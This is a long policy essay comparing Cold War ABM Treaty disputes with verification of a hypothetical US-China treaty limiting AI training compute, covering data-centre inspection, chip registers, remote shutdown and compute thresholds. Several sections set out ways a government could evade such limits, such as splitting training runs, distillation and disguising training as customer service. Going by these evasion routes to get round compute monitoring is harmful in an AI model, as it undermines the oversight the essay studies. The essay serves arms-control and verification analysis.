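| Russian papers from 2001 | Officials refuse wider testing because of the 1985 reinterpretation | They refuse it because they fear a growing American defence |

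The public record fits the last column better in all three cases, although governments do not always give their real reasons. An official who distrusted Russia might well have left that out of a note praising the new friendship. On present evidence, the compliance disputes explain little of why the United States withdrew. They may explain somewhat more of why the two governments had no compromise ready when Bush decided he wanted a national missile defence.

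### What happened to the limits on offensive weapons

START II is the clearest example of a treaty that the withdrawal ended, though it was already close to failing. It would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads, but Russia had tied it to the 1997 agreements, which Bush rejected. In November 2001 he and Putin decided to bypass START II and make deeper cuts. Russia formally abandoned it on 14 June 2002, the day after the ABM Treaty ended.

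The US withdrawal did not stop reductions in strategic nuclear arms. On 24 May 2002 Bush and Putin signed the Moscow Treaty, which limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed strategic warheads by the end of 2012. Under START I, each side had just cut its warheads from more than 10,000 in 1990 to fewer than 6,000. The Bush administration initially wanted to make the new cuts without a treaty, while Russia insisted on a binding one. Kile suggests that Putin may have reacted so mildly to the withdrawal partly because he hoped to get a binding treaty. The resulting treaty was short and had no verification rules of its own. Russia also needed the cuts because it could not afford to replace its ageing missiles.

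The Soviet Union warned in 1991 that it would leave START I if the United States violated the ABM Treaty. The Congressional Research Service's *Ballistic Missile Defense and Offensive Arms Reductions* points out that Russia did not carry out a similar threat in 2002. Russia repeated the warning when it signed New START in 2010, this time about any American defence that threatened its nuclear forces.

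The withdrawal's effect on Russia's new weapons is harder to judge. In 2018 Putin presented a long-range hypersonic glider, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo, and called them a response to the end of the ABM Treaty. The Carnegie Endowment (2021), a research institute, says history appears to support him, because Russia first tested the glider in about 2004. It adds that China, which has similar fears, has put multiple warheads on some of its missiles. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), a think tank that favours missile defence, rejects this kind of explanation, arguing that American defences have not started arms races and that American restraint has not stopped other countries' build-ups.

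The date of the glider's first test is weaker support for Putin's claim than it looks, because a weapon that could fly in 2004 was probably in development before the United States withdrew. Its designers may still have had American defences in mind, since Moscow had worried about them from 1983 onwards. The design of the weapons is better evidence. A torpedo that crosses an ocean and a cruise missile that can approach from any direction are expensive ways to deliver a warhead, and they make most sense for a country that expects its ordinary missiles to face a defence. But the American system of the time could have stopped at most dozens of Russia's hundreds of missiles. Russian planners were presumably preparing for what the United States might build later, and a treaty in force would have eased that fear, though it is less clear that it would have kept Russia from building the weapons.

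### Missile defence and arms control in late 2026

The United States is now planning the kind of defence that Russia feared. In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a system, later called Golden Dome, to protect the country against every kind of missile attack, including those by Russia and China. In September 2026 General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said that the more modest first stage would, by 2028, concentrate on attacks by rogue states and surprise strikes on the country's leaders. A second stage, with technologies such as directed energy, is due by 2035.

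The programme also includes interceptors in orbit. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that twelve contractors had passed ground tests by August and that flight tests will begin in 2027. Article V would have banned those flights. Guetlein puts the cost of his programme at $185 billion over ten years, while the Congressional Budget Office estimates that a system able to carry out Trump's whole order would cost $1.2 trillion over twenty. In September the Senate's Republican leader indicated that Congress was unlikely to approve an extra $18 billion Trump had requested for 2027.

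New START expired in February 2026, so the United States and Russia no longer have a bilateral limit on strategic offensive weapons either, for the first time in decades. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported informal understanding to do nothing drastic for six months, a period that would have ended in August. The 2002 withdrawal did not by itself cause New START to lapse. The treaty had a fixed end date, and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine.

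Missile defence does make a replacement harder to negotiate. In September the Russian diplomat Gennady Gatilov said that American plans to put weapons in orbit endangered talks on a successor (Fenin, *Атомный разрыв*, Izvestia, 2026). Trump wants a new agreement to include China, which has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000 (*Trump, Xi, Putin hold first-ever three-way talks*, The Korea Times, 2026). China has consistently refused to join three-way talks on reductions while its arsenal is so much smaller.

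On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no date for it and announced no negotiations on limiting weapons, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

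## AI data centres and the problem of judging a facility's purpose

At Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump and Xi also agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions that use AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how this would work. Xi and President Joe Biden had made a narrower promise in Lima in 2024, to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In mid-2026, the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* still described the Lima promise as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

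American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the talks lapsed after the American administration changed. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to restart them (Xiao (2026), *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). Officials met in September as part of the trade negotiations, according to the Chinese commerce ministry (Global Times (2026), *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*). Later that month the two leaders agreed to hold further talks in November and to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (Wu (2026), *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), while Beijing calls them the AI dialogue. By mid-November neither government had announced who would staff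 the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes (2026), *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*.

None of these commitments limits how large a model either country may train or lets one country inspect the other's data centres, so a body like the SCC would have no equivalent of the ABM Treaty to discuss.

Such limits exist only as proposals, mostly from researchers outside government. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that AI far more capable than humans could cause human extinction. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations and require approval for runs above 10<sup>22</sup>. By mid-2025, developers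 had already trained 50 to 100 models above the higher limit. Scher and colleagues admit that governments are not yet willing to sign such a treaty.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a plan for a drastic slowdown, which Larsen (2026) discusses in *Plan A*. Mark Daley, a professor at Western University in Canada, considers a weaker bargain in *Proving the Negative* (2026). Under it, the United States and China could train models of any size but would have to declare large training runs in advance and let monitors observe them.

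### The radar and the data centre, clue by clue

Under any of these agreements, analysts would again have to judge a building's purpose from the outside, as American analysts did at Krasnoyarsk. Engineers train an AI model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Running the finished model for customers, without changing its weights, is called inference. The same chips can do both jobs and can also run scientific simulations, so a large data centre is a dual-use facility.

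The comparison with the radar is an inference. Scher and colleagues cite the ABM Treaty as a precedent for a narrower point, that countries should not interfere with each other's satellites. Daley takes his lessons from the history of nuclear test bans.

| Clue at Krasnoyarsk | Nearest equivalent at a data centre | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Site far inland | Location | Very little, since chips work anywhere with power and cables |
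| Direction and tilt of the antennas | None | Nothing |
| Size of the antennas | Floor area, power supply and cooling | Roughly how many chips there are |
| Wavelength of about 2 metres | Speed of the links between chips | Whether the centre suits large training runs |
| Likeness to known warning radars | Likeness to a known training centre | A little, though one design can serve both uses |
| No protection against nuclear attack | Few backup generators | Perhaps training, since a run can restart from a saved copy but customers expect no interruption |

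The links between the chips are probably the best of these clues. In a large training run, thousands of chips work on the same model and constantly exchange results. With 2025 methods, training needed much faster links than inference did. A hall with slow cables was therefore poorly suited to training, much as a radar with a 2-metre wavelength was poorly suited to guiding interceptors. But satellite images do not show the cables, and fast links do not prove that anyone is training, because an operator may also want them for serving very large models.

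Satellite images are more useful for finding data centres than for judging their purpose. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find centres with the computing power of as few as 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips from their size and power use, but are unsure about centres with the equivalent of 1,000. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement to stronger checks.

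The biggest difference between the two cases is how quickly the facility's use can change. The Krasnoyarsk radar's location, direction and wavelength were part of its construction, and the Soviet Union would have needed years to rebuild it for another purpose. A data centre's operator can switch from serving customers to training a model by loading different software, perhaps within hours, with no visible change to the building. An inspector who finds the chips serving customers therefore doesn't know what they will be doing a few days later. The operator can also put newer chips in an old hall, which would be much harder to see from above than the new American radars at Thule and Fylingdales.

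### Where the lead time is

A treaty that limited only the use of chips would give very little warning of a violation. An H100 can perform at most 989 trillion calculations a second in the number format commonly used for training. At half that rate, 100,000 of them would perform about 5 × 10<sup>19</sup> calculations a second and pass the proposed limit of 10<sup>24</sup> calculations in less than six hours. A run a hundred times larger would take a little over three weeks. The Krasnoyarsk radar would have taken about eight years to build.

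But a country needs the chips first, and those take much longer to obtain. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML supplies. A large centre also needs substations and power lines, which take time to build and which satellites can photograph during construction. Limits on chips and power could therefore preserve lead time, as the ABM Treaty's radar rules did.

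Scher and colleagues estimate that if countries gave up their AI chips and the factories that make them, a government that changed its mind might need a decade or more to catch up. They rejected this option because people would lose the use of existing AI. Their draft agreement allows chips in monitored centres and relies on inspectors to notice misuse, though they acknowledge that this may leave other countries too little time to respond. The ABM Treaty was stricter, since Article I forbade even "a base" for a nationwide missile defence.

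The draft limits how much the base could grow. Its governing council could cap yearly chip production to stop a country from stockpiling chips before it withdrew. The rules on selling chip-making machines are tighter than those on selling chips, because a chip is useful for only a few years, while a factory could keep supplying a country long after it had left the treaty.

### Counting the chips and watching them work

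Under the draft, each country would first have 120 days to find every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and place it in a declared facility. It would hand over a register of the chips' locations, types, serial numbers and connections, and update it every 90 days. Owners would have to give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would still be counted until inspectors had certified their destruction, and monitors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre.

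A rival would learn from the register how much computing power the country had, but not what the chips were doing. Daley warns that such information could show how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks were. The information would also be useful to anyone planning an attack. Scher and colleagues see some benefit in this vulnerability, because other countries could more easily disable the chips of a government that broke the agreement.

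Inspectors and tamper-proof cameras would monitor the declared centres continuously. For a run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, the developer would have to show its code and data and get written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Inspectors could also count chips, trace cables and confirm that unused equipment was switched off. They might see trade secrets or military work, and the draft forbids them to take data away. The draft also lets governments restrict foreign inspectors' access to sensitive sites. Armies and intelligence services would probably insist on this, but it weakens inspection where a government could most easily hide something.

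The draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country at suspicious sites, including undeclared ones, with access within 24 hours. A country could stop a training run in that time, but it could not remove thousands of chips unnoticed. The approval rule is a more serious weakness, because each inspection needs the consensus of a council whose first members would be the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection on its own territory, much as either party could block decisions in the SCC.

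At a declared centre, inspectors would also need to know what thousands of chips had been doing. Baker and colleagues describe a method in which the operator records every job, including the model, code and data it used. Inspectors rerun some of these jobs on a separate cluster that both countries trust and check whether the results match. They also use power meters to estimate the centre's total computing and compare it with the total in the records. A large gap would suggest that the operator had left some jobs out.

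The models and data in those records are among a company's most valuable secrets, so inspectors would need equipment that could repeat the jobs without letting anyone copy the models or data. Even summaries could reveal sensitive information. Daley points out that a series of them might show how often a laboratory ran experiments, and that a rival could keep the data and analyse it later with better AI.

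Hardware could do some of the checking. Chips could keep a secure log of their own activity, or devices on the cables between them could intercept the traffic and compare it with the declared job. Baker and colleagues think that chips with built-in checks could eventually give the most precise results, but both countries would have to trust the chips' manufacturers. Engineers could add the cable devices to existing chips, though the strongest versions would need redesigned equipment. The MIRI draft also provides for chips that its council could switch off remotely. That power would be dangerous if misused, and Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve its use.

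Governments could also rely on people, by protecting whistleblowers, interviewing staff and using their own spies. These methods need little new technology, but they work only if someone who knows about a violation reveals it, deliberately or by accident. Because a government could try to defeat any single check, Baker and colleagues recommend several that work independently.

### What inspectors could use today

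Most of the technical checks are not ready. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that secure monitoring features for chips would take two to five years to develop, and in late 2025 they knew of no significant progress since that estimate. More people have since taken up the problem. Over 100 researchers and engineers discussed it at a meeting in May 2026, according to the research organisation FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes some of the engineers working on it.

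Physical access can often replace the missing technology, as Scher and Thiergart (2024) argued in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. For now, though, inspectors might have to ask for a complete shutdown. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert who surveyed the field in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, thinks that a treaty to pause training today would probably require closing data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. The MIRI draft similarly requires operators to switch off any chips that inspectors cannot adequately check. A shutdown would be very costly but easy to verify, because a centre that draws almost no power cannot be training a large model.

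Some researchers would keep the data centres open but ban all training for a time, so that inspectors would only have to confirm that the chips were running approved, finished models. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, says that *AI 2040* starts with this approach and allows verified training later. Lui thinks the method is useful but warns against relying on it alone. It is simpler than checking the size of each training run, but it would also stop harmless training.

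It would not limit what the finished models did, either. In 2025 Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence just by running. They warned that more capable models would also need monitoring in use, which would be much harder. Models have improved greatly since then, so a treaty that treated all inference as harmless would be riskier now.

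### An invented case: training inside a customer-service centre

Suppose a treaty like the MIRI draft is in force, and a country declares that a data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents serves customers. A rival suspects that some of the chips are training a new model. The rival can show that the centre uses almost as much power at night as during the day, although customers should be asleep, and that the operator has bought very fast network equipment. The host country answers that the centre has customers in several time zones, runs less urgent jobs at night, and needs fast links to serve its largest models.

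The host's answer could be entirely true. The direction the Krasnoyarsk radar faced contradicted the Soviet explanation, but the rival can see nothing from outside the data centre that contradicts the host's answer in the same way.

Inspectors with meters and workload records could do better. If the recorded jobs explain 95 per cent of the computing they estimate from the meters, the rest might be measurement error. But 5 per cent of this centre's capacity is about 2.5 × 10<sup>18</sup> calculations a second, enough to pass the limit of 10<sup>24</sup> in less than five days. A prohibited run could therefore be mistaken for measurement error. A run a hundred times larger would take more than a year at that rate, so comparing records with meter readings would be much better at catching a very large run than one just over the limit. Baker and colleagues list modelling how much power a given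 job should use as an unsolved research problem.

An exemption by purpose would make the rival's task harder. If the treaty, like Agreed Statement F, used the words "for the purposes of" and exempted any centre built to serve customers, the host could produce genuine customer records and claim the exemption. The rival would then have to prove what the remaining chips were for. The Soviet claim about space tracking was partly true in the same way. The exemption would work even worse for a data centre than for a radar, because a centre that qualified on the day it was declared could be training AI models a week later.

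Scher and colleagues avoid much of this problem by limiting the number of calculations, whatever their purpose. Under their draft, unauthorised development above the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". A rival would have to show that a large training run took place, but not why.

They do allow exceptions for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars, including some runs above the main limit. These exceptions are safer than the one in Statement F because an international body would decide on them and oversee the larger runs, and either the United States or China could veto them. Officials would still have to judge whether a large medical model could also do other things.

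A rule about a data centre's equipment would be easier to check than one about its purpose. The draft allows limits on the speed of the links between chips, so a treaty could require slow links in any centre declared as serving customers. Like the ABM Treaty's periphery rule, this would depend on something inspectors could observe. Replacing the cables for 100,000 chips would take time and leave purchase records, which would restore some warning of a switch to training. But the rule would lose its value if engineers learned to train large models over slow links.

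### Where the comparison is weak

The Soviet government owned the Krasnoyarsk radar and chose its site. Companies own most large data centres, and many rent computing power to others, so a government could deny in good faith that anyone was training a model and still be wrong. Daley adds that laboratories, cloud companies and chipmakers would have to do much of the monitoring, and that each has its own secrets and incentives.

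Private ownership doesn't rule out inspection. Scher and colleagues point out that the United States already stations two government inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. Their draft would also let companies keep their chips. But the nuclear inspectors work for the American government. American and Chinese companies would object much more strongly to an official from the other country near their newest models.

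An AI agreement would also have to satisfy more countries. In the 1970s and 1980s, only the two parties to the ABM Treaty could have built a large national missile defence. If the United States and China stopped advancing AI and nobody else did, Scher and colleagues think the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but its disputed status would make it hard to join a treaty with China. The drafters suggest that it could declare itself bound, as it has done with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The small number of chip suppliers helps, because a few governments could control most of the supply even if many countries had data centres.

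Secrecy is the main weakness in comparing Krasnoyarsk with AI data centres. American satellites collected much of the evidence on Krasnoyarsk without Soviet permission, and the congressional visitors could learn that the walls were thin without learning much else of military value. Daley cites two arms control scholars, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who contrast missile silos, which are large and easy to recognise, with biotechnology, where a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Daley places large AI clusters between the two. The building is as visible as a silo, but finding out what the chips are doing may require looking at the models, data and military work that their owner most wants to protect.

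Daley expects this to produce a vicious circle. A government that fears spying gives inspectors less information, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement use that uncertainty to demand more access, which makes the first government more afraid of spying. Better monitoring may not help, because the same tools that detect a forbidden run can extract other secrets from the data. He proposes designing each check to reveal whether the country complied and as little else as possible, and to let the inspected country confirm what left the site. He calls it "conjecture" whether anyone can build a system like this that would withstand a hostile state.

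## How the terms of an AI agreement could be reread or outgrown

Even if inspectors could see everything inside a data centre, governments could still argue about what an agreement banned. This happened with the ABM Treaty in three ways. In 1985 the Reagan administration reread the text so that it no longer banned testing lasers in orbit. SDI's engineers designed their experiments to stay just within the treaty's definitions. And by the 1990s the United States was building fast interceptors for shorter-range missiles, but the treaty didn't specify how fast a missile had to fly to count as strategic. An AI agreement could run into all three problems, probably sooner, because AI methods change much faster than missiles did.

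### Rereading the words

The United States and China have already worded one promise differently. In September 2026 the White House announced a communication channel for "SI incidents" ("SI" is short for "super intelligence"), while the Chinese State Council announced one for "AI incidents". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The two terms mean the same thing for now, because Trump dislikes the word "AI" and uses "super intelligence" instead. But researchers generally use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people. A later president could claim that the United States had promised to report only incidents involving such systems, and Beijing would point to its own text. The leaders' promise in Shenzhen about "major" military decisions could be reread in a similar way.

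The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues does more than the ABM Treaty did to prevent a repeat of the 1985 argument. Its definition of the methods used to build frontier models is open-ended and includes the words "new methods may be created in the future". Its definition of AI also extends beyond machine learning, because Scher and colleagues feared that researchers would otherwise switch to techniques the wording didn't cover. They admit the definition may be too broad and needs refining so that it clearly excludes harmless programs such as spellcheckers.

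The draft still leaves room for argument about what counts as one training run. It limits any training run to 10<sup>24</sup> calculations and further training of an existing model to 10<sup>23</sup>, but it does not specify whether several runs on the same model count together. A developer could give a model ten more runs of 9 × 10<sup>22</sup> calculations each, adding 9 × 10<sup>23</sup>, and argue that no run had broken the limit. A rival could answer that the draft's definition includes training in stages, so the whole series was one run. American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve each of these runs, which would at least reveal the pattern. But runs below 10<sup>22</sup> need no approval, and a hundred runs just below that threshold would add almost 10<sup>24</sup> calculations.

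One more sentence in the treaty would settle whether later fine-tuning counts towards a model's training total. California's SB 53, a 2025 law that requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and includes later fine-tuning in that total.

The draft's research rules would be harder to repair. They restrict work that advances general abilities but allow work on particular applications, including "scientific discovery". A model that gets better at designing experiments may also get better at designing AI, and two governments could disagree in good faith about which kind of research had produced the model.

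### Numbers and capabilities

SB 53 defines the models it covers by the amount of compute used to train them. A law or treaty can instead define systems by what they are able to do, such as most of the work of AI research. The draft by Scher and colleagues uses both kinds of definition. It defines superintelligence as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity", but its working limits are numbers, so inspectors would never have to test for that ability.

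The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, also combines the two. It sets extra requirements for general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Because the definition compares a model with the most advanced ones, a capability that once counted as high-impact may stop counting as the best models improve, although it is no less dangerous than before.

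Capability limits have recently gained support. In September 2026 American lawmakers unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence permanently (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). On 30 November OpenAI called on AI companies to agree on how far their systems may surpass people. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that these limits could loosen as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. The last condition could be reread, because people are more capable when they work with AI. If the limits are measured against people using AI, every new model could raise the limit on the next one.

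| Change or check | Limit on training compute | Limit on ability to do AI research |
|---|---|---|
| More computing when the model is in use | Misses the gain | Covers it, if testers let the model run long enough |
| Distillation (training a small model on a larger one's outputs) | Misses much of the computing behind the small model | Covers it |
| Cheaper algorithms | Permits more capable models each year | Covers them |
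| Checking before training | Possible from the number of chips and the time planned | Nobody can reliably predict the result |
| Checking after training | Possible from records and power use | Depends on tests that a developer could manipulate |

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities, but they chose to limit training compute because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and testing the finished model may be too late. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that the leading openly available models each take up only about a terabyte, so a government could easily copy one and could hardly prove that it had deleted every copy.

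A capability is also difficult to define. Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that nobody has yet defined levels of capability that would hold up against developers trying to get around them. "Most AI research" might mean most of the tasks, most of the working hours or most of the valuable results. Whether a model meets the definition could also depend on how long it runs and what tools it has. A capability definition is therefore easier to reread than a number, though harder to outgrow.

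A treaty could use a numerical threshold only to decide which models inspectors examine. *New AI safety treaty paper out* describes such a proposal, in which training above a compute threshold requires strict oversight, including audits of the model. The audits could look at capabilities directly, but a dangerous model trained below the threshold would not be audited.

### Building around a number

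Scher and colleagues anticipated some ways to get around their limits. For example, a developer cannot lower its operation count by using a less precise number format, because the draft counts total operations or their equivalent in a standard format, whichever is higher.

Distillation is harder to deal with. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of a larger model's capabilities with about 3 per cent of the computing needed to train the larger model, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The draft would let people keep running existing models, including those whose training exceeded its main limit. A developer could use those models to write training examples for a smaller one. The draft counts only calculations that change a model's parameters, so writing the examples seems to fall outside the limit. Inspectors would have some control, because training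 above 10<sup>22</sup> calculations may use only approved methods, including for generating data.

Developers can also get better results from a finished model by letting it work longer on each problem. The draft does not treat this as training, since the model stays the same. The gains can be large. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a finding that, on some benchmarks, reasoning models were as big an improvement as the Transformer, the design behind modern language models. If running existing models for longer made them dangerous, Barnett thinks governments might have to monitor how people use them. He adds that this could be manageable if the longer runs took so much computing that only large, already monitored clusters could handle them.

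A developer might also spread one training run over many small clusters. The draft leaves 16-chip clusters unmonitored, and its drafters estimate that one would need about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> calculations and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. Ten working together with no loss of efficiency would reach 10<sup>24</sup> in about 73 days. The draft forbids owners from networking clusters this way and bans research into training methods that would make it practical. Barnett suggests that internet providers could also look for suspicious traffic, though a skilled adversary might disguise it.

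### How quickly a threshold ages

A threshold also weakens when nobody is trying to evade it, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of f each year, then after n years a limit of C permits capabilities that would have needed C × f<sup>n</sup> when the limit was set.

In February 2026 Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI gave his best guess for f as about 10, with an 80 per cent chance that it lies between 2 and 50. The table applies those values to a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> calculations.

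| Years after the limit is set | f = 2 | f = 10 | f = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 10<sup>25</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 2 | 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 10<sup>26</sup> | 2.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> |
| 3 | 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 10<sup>27</sup> | 1.25 × 10<sup>29</sup> |

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> calculations to train. Developers could legally train an equally capable model seven months after the limit was set if f is 10, or after two years if f is 2. The middle figure for the third year, 10<sup>27</sup>, is a very large run. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the largest known AI data centre has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips. At half its maximum speed, that centre would take about 16 days to complete the run.

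Scher and colleagues based their limit on the algorithms of mid-2025 and set it low to leave some margin. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gave the same number in May 2026. If f is 10, what the limit permits grew about twentyfold between August 2025 and December 2026, so negotiators who copied the number today would adopt a much weaker rule than the original.

Governments could lower the limit each year to keep up, but not for long. To keep banning the same capability, they would have to lower it to C / f<sup>n</sup> after n years. If f is 10, the limit falls from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>22</sup> in two years, and an unmonitored cluster of 16 chips can reach the new limit in about a week. If f is 3, the rate Scher and colleagues used, the same fall takes a little over four years. After that, inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller clusters, and eventually home computers. The drafters restrict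 research as well as training mainly for this reason, since successful restrictions would reduce f.

The estimates of f are poor. Epoch AI's survey found error bars running from 1.1 to 300, partly because companies often do not disclose how much computing they used. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also arrived at a median of about 10, but calls its method "quite unreliable". MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found rates of 16 to 60 using models released between 2023 and 2025. Falling prices are a worse guide, because they also reflect cheaper hardware. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate by Gundlach and colleagues of about 3.2 a year, based on the falling price of running openly available models after removing the effect of cheaper hardware.

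A treaty would probably change the rate too. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that some improvements save more computing in larger training runs, so much of the measured progress may have come from scaling up. A cap would prevent that scaling, which suggests a lower f. But AI systems are doing a growing share of AI research, and Barnett warns that restrictions aimed at human researchers would be much less effective if AI could do the work. A value of 10 is a reasonable starting point, but the table's first row already spans a factor of 25, and nobody could confidently choose a fixed number to last even two years.

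### Safeguards and their costs

The draft treaty contains several of the protections that the ABM Treaty lacked.

| Safeguard | In the draft treaty | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed negotiating record | No | Delegates may have to discuss secret work |
| Agreed statements with numbers | Yes, in the definitions, with annexes still to write | The numbers age |
| Scheduled revision | A conference every three years | Governments may reopen settled bargains |
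| Technical body that updates limits | Yes, subject to American and Chinese vetoes | Officials can change what a country agreed to |
| Advance notice of new readings | No, but a government must answer questions within five days | Routine technical rulings may become diplomatic disputes |
| Legislative conditions | No | They bind only one country |
| Outside adjudication | No | It is slow, and powerful states may ignore it |
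| Long withdrawal notice | 12 months | Countries may refuse to join |

A signed record of the negotiations would have helped in 1985, when Sofaer and his critics had to argue largely from American cables and memoranda. The two delegations negotiating an AI treaty could record how its terms apply to specific cases, such as whether ten short training runs on one model count as one long run. But they would have to name the technologies they had in mind. Nixon forbade his delegates to do that in 1971 because the United States had a secret laser programme, and governments with secret AI projects might give their delegates the same order.

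Three years is too long to wait for a review. If f is 10, a developer could by then do within the limit what would have taken a thousand times as much computing when the limit was set. Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, expects any standard to need revisiting within a year or two, and the drafters say that their interval may have to be shorter.

The draft therefore relies mainly on its technical body. In an emergency, the body's director-general can change a training limit immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the governing council approves it. The United States and China would each have a veto on the council. A veto would keep the old limit in force, and the old limit permits more every year, so a government that wanted a weaker treaty would only have to block updates. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues,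 2024) gives a precedent from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls by consensus, where critics have accused Russia of blocking updates to the control lists.

Article XIV of a sister draft published online, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lets the technical body change definitions with a majority vote of the council. That would stop one country from blocking an update, though only in a council with more than two members. A country could also have to obey a limit it had voted against.

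Negotiators could instead make the limit fall automatically each year unless the council agreed to keep it, so a government's veto would make the treaty stricter. But if the negotiators overestimated f, the limit would soon block harmless work, and both governments would have to agree to correct it.

The EU and California have simpler arrangements because each has one legislature in charge. The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold, and a California agency must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions every year from 2027.

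A legislative condition like the one the Senate attached to the INF Treaty in 1988 could stop an American president from reinterpreting an AI agreement alone. China has no legislature that could similarly restrain its leaders, so the condition might leave the United States with the stricter obligations. The condition would also require a treaty that the Senate votes on, but Trump and Xi have so far made only understandings between leaders.

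No outside court would interpret the draft. The council decides by consensus whether a country has violated it, so either the United States or China could block a finding against itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention, a model for the draft, encourages its members to take disputes to the International Court of Justice where appropriate. A court might help settle the meaning of a phrase but would probably be too slow to stop a training run that takes weeks.

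### The risk of a rigid text

Finke argues for flexibility because he expects governments to change their minds about AI's risks and benefits faster than they do in other fields. If a treaty leaves them no acceptable way to respond, they are more likely to violate it. He proposes a compute limit that lasts five years while a new organisation works out the conditions for raising it. If the governments could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the limit for two years or end it. He recognises that fixed terms have a drawback, because companies that expected the limit to expire would spend the last years preparing for much larger training runs.

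Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, gives a different reason to leave room for change. The strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. For example, inspections to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons at first covered only research reactors and later expanded to all of a country's nuclear facilities. Such growth would have been harder if governments had needed a new treaty each time they wanted to tighten the terms.

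The ABM Treaty only partly supports the argument for flexibility. More adjustable limits might have delayed the American withdrawal, but Bush wanted a national missile defence, which the treaty existed to prevent. Adjustable limits can keep a government in an agreement if it still shares the agreement's aim, but probably not if it has rejected that aim.

The proposals also differ on how hard it should be to leave. Finke recommends four months' notice, compared with the ABM Treaty's six. He is mainly worried that a country outside the agreement might catch up, and the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre took about four months. Scher and colleagues are more worried about the country that leaves. They would require 12 months' notice, during which the country would have to surrender or disable its large AI clusters and chip-making equipment. Afterwards, other countries could still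 use force against its facilities if they had credible evidence that it was developing superintelligence.

Those terms would make withdrawal much less tempting, but they would also give a dissatisfied government a strong reason to reinterpret the agreement instead. In 1985 the United States could have left the ABM Treaty with six months' notice and kept all its weapons, yet the Reagan administration preferred to reinterpret it. A government that had to give up its AI chips if it left would have much more reason to do the same.
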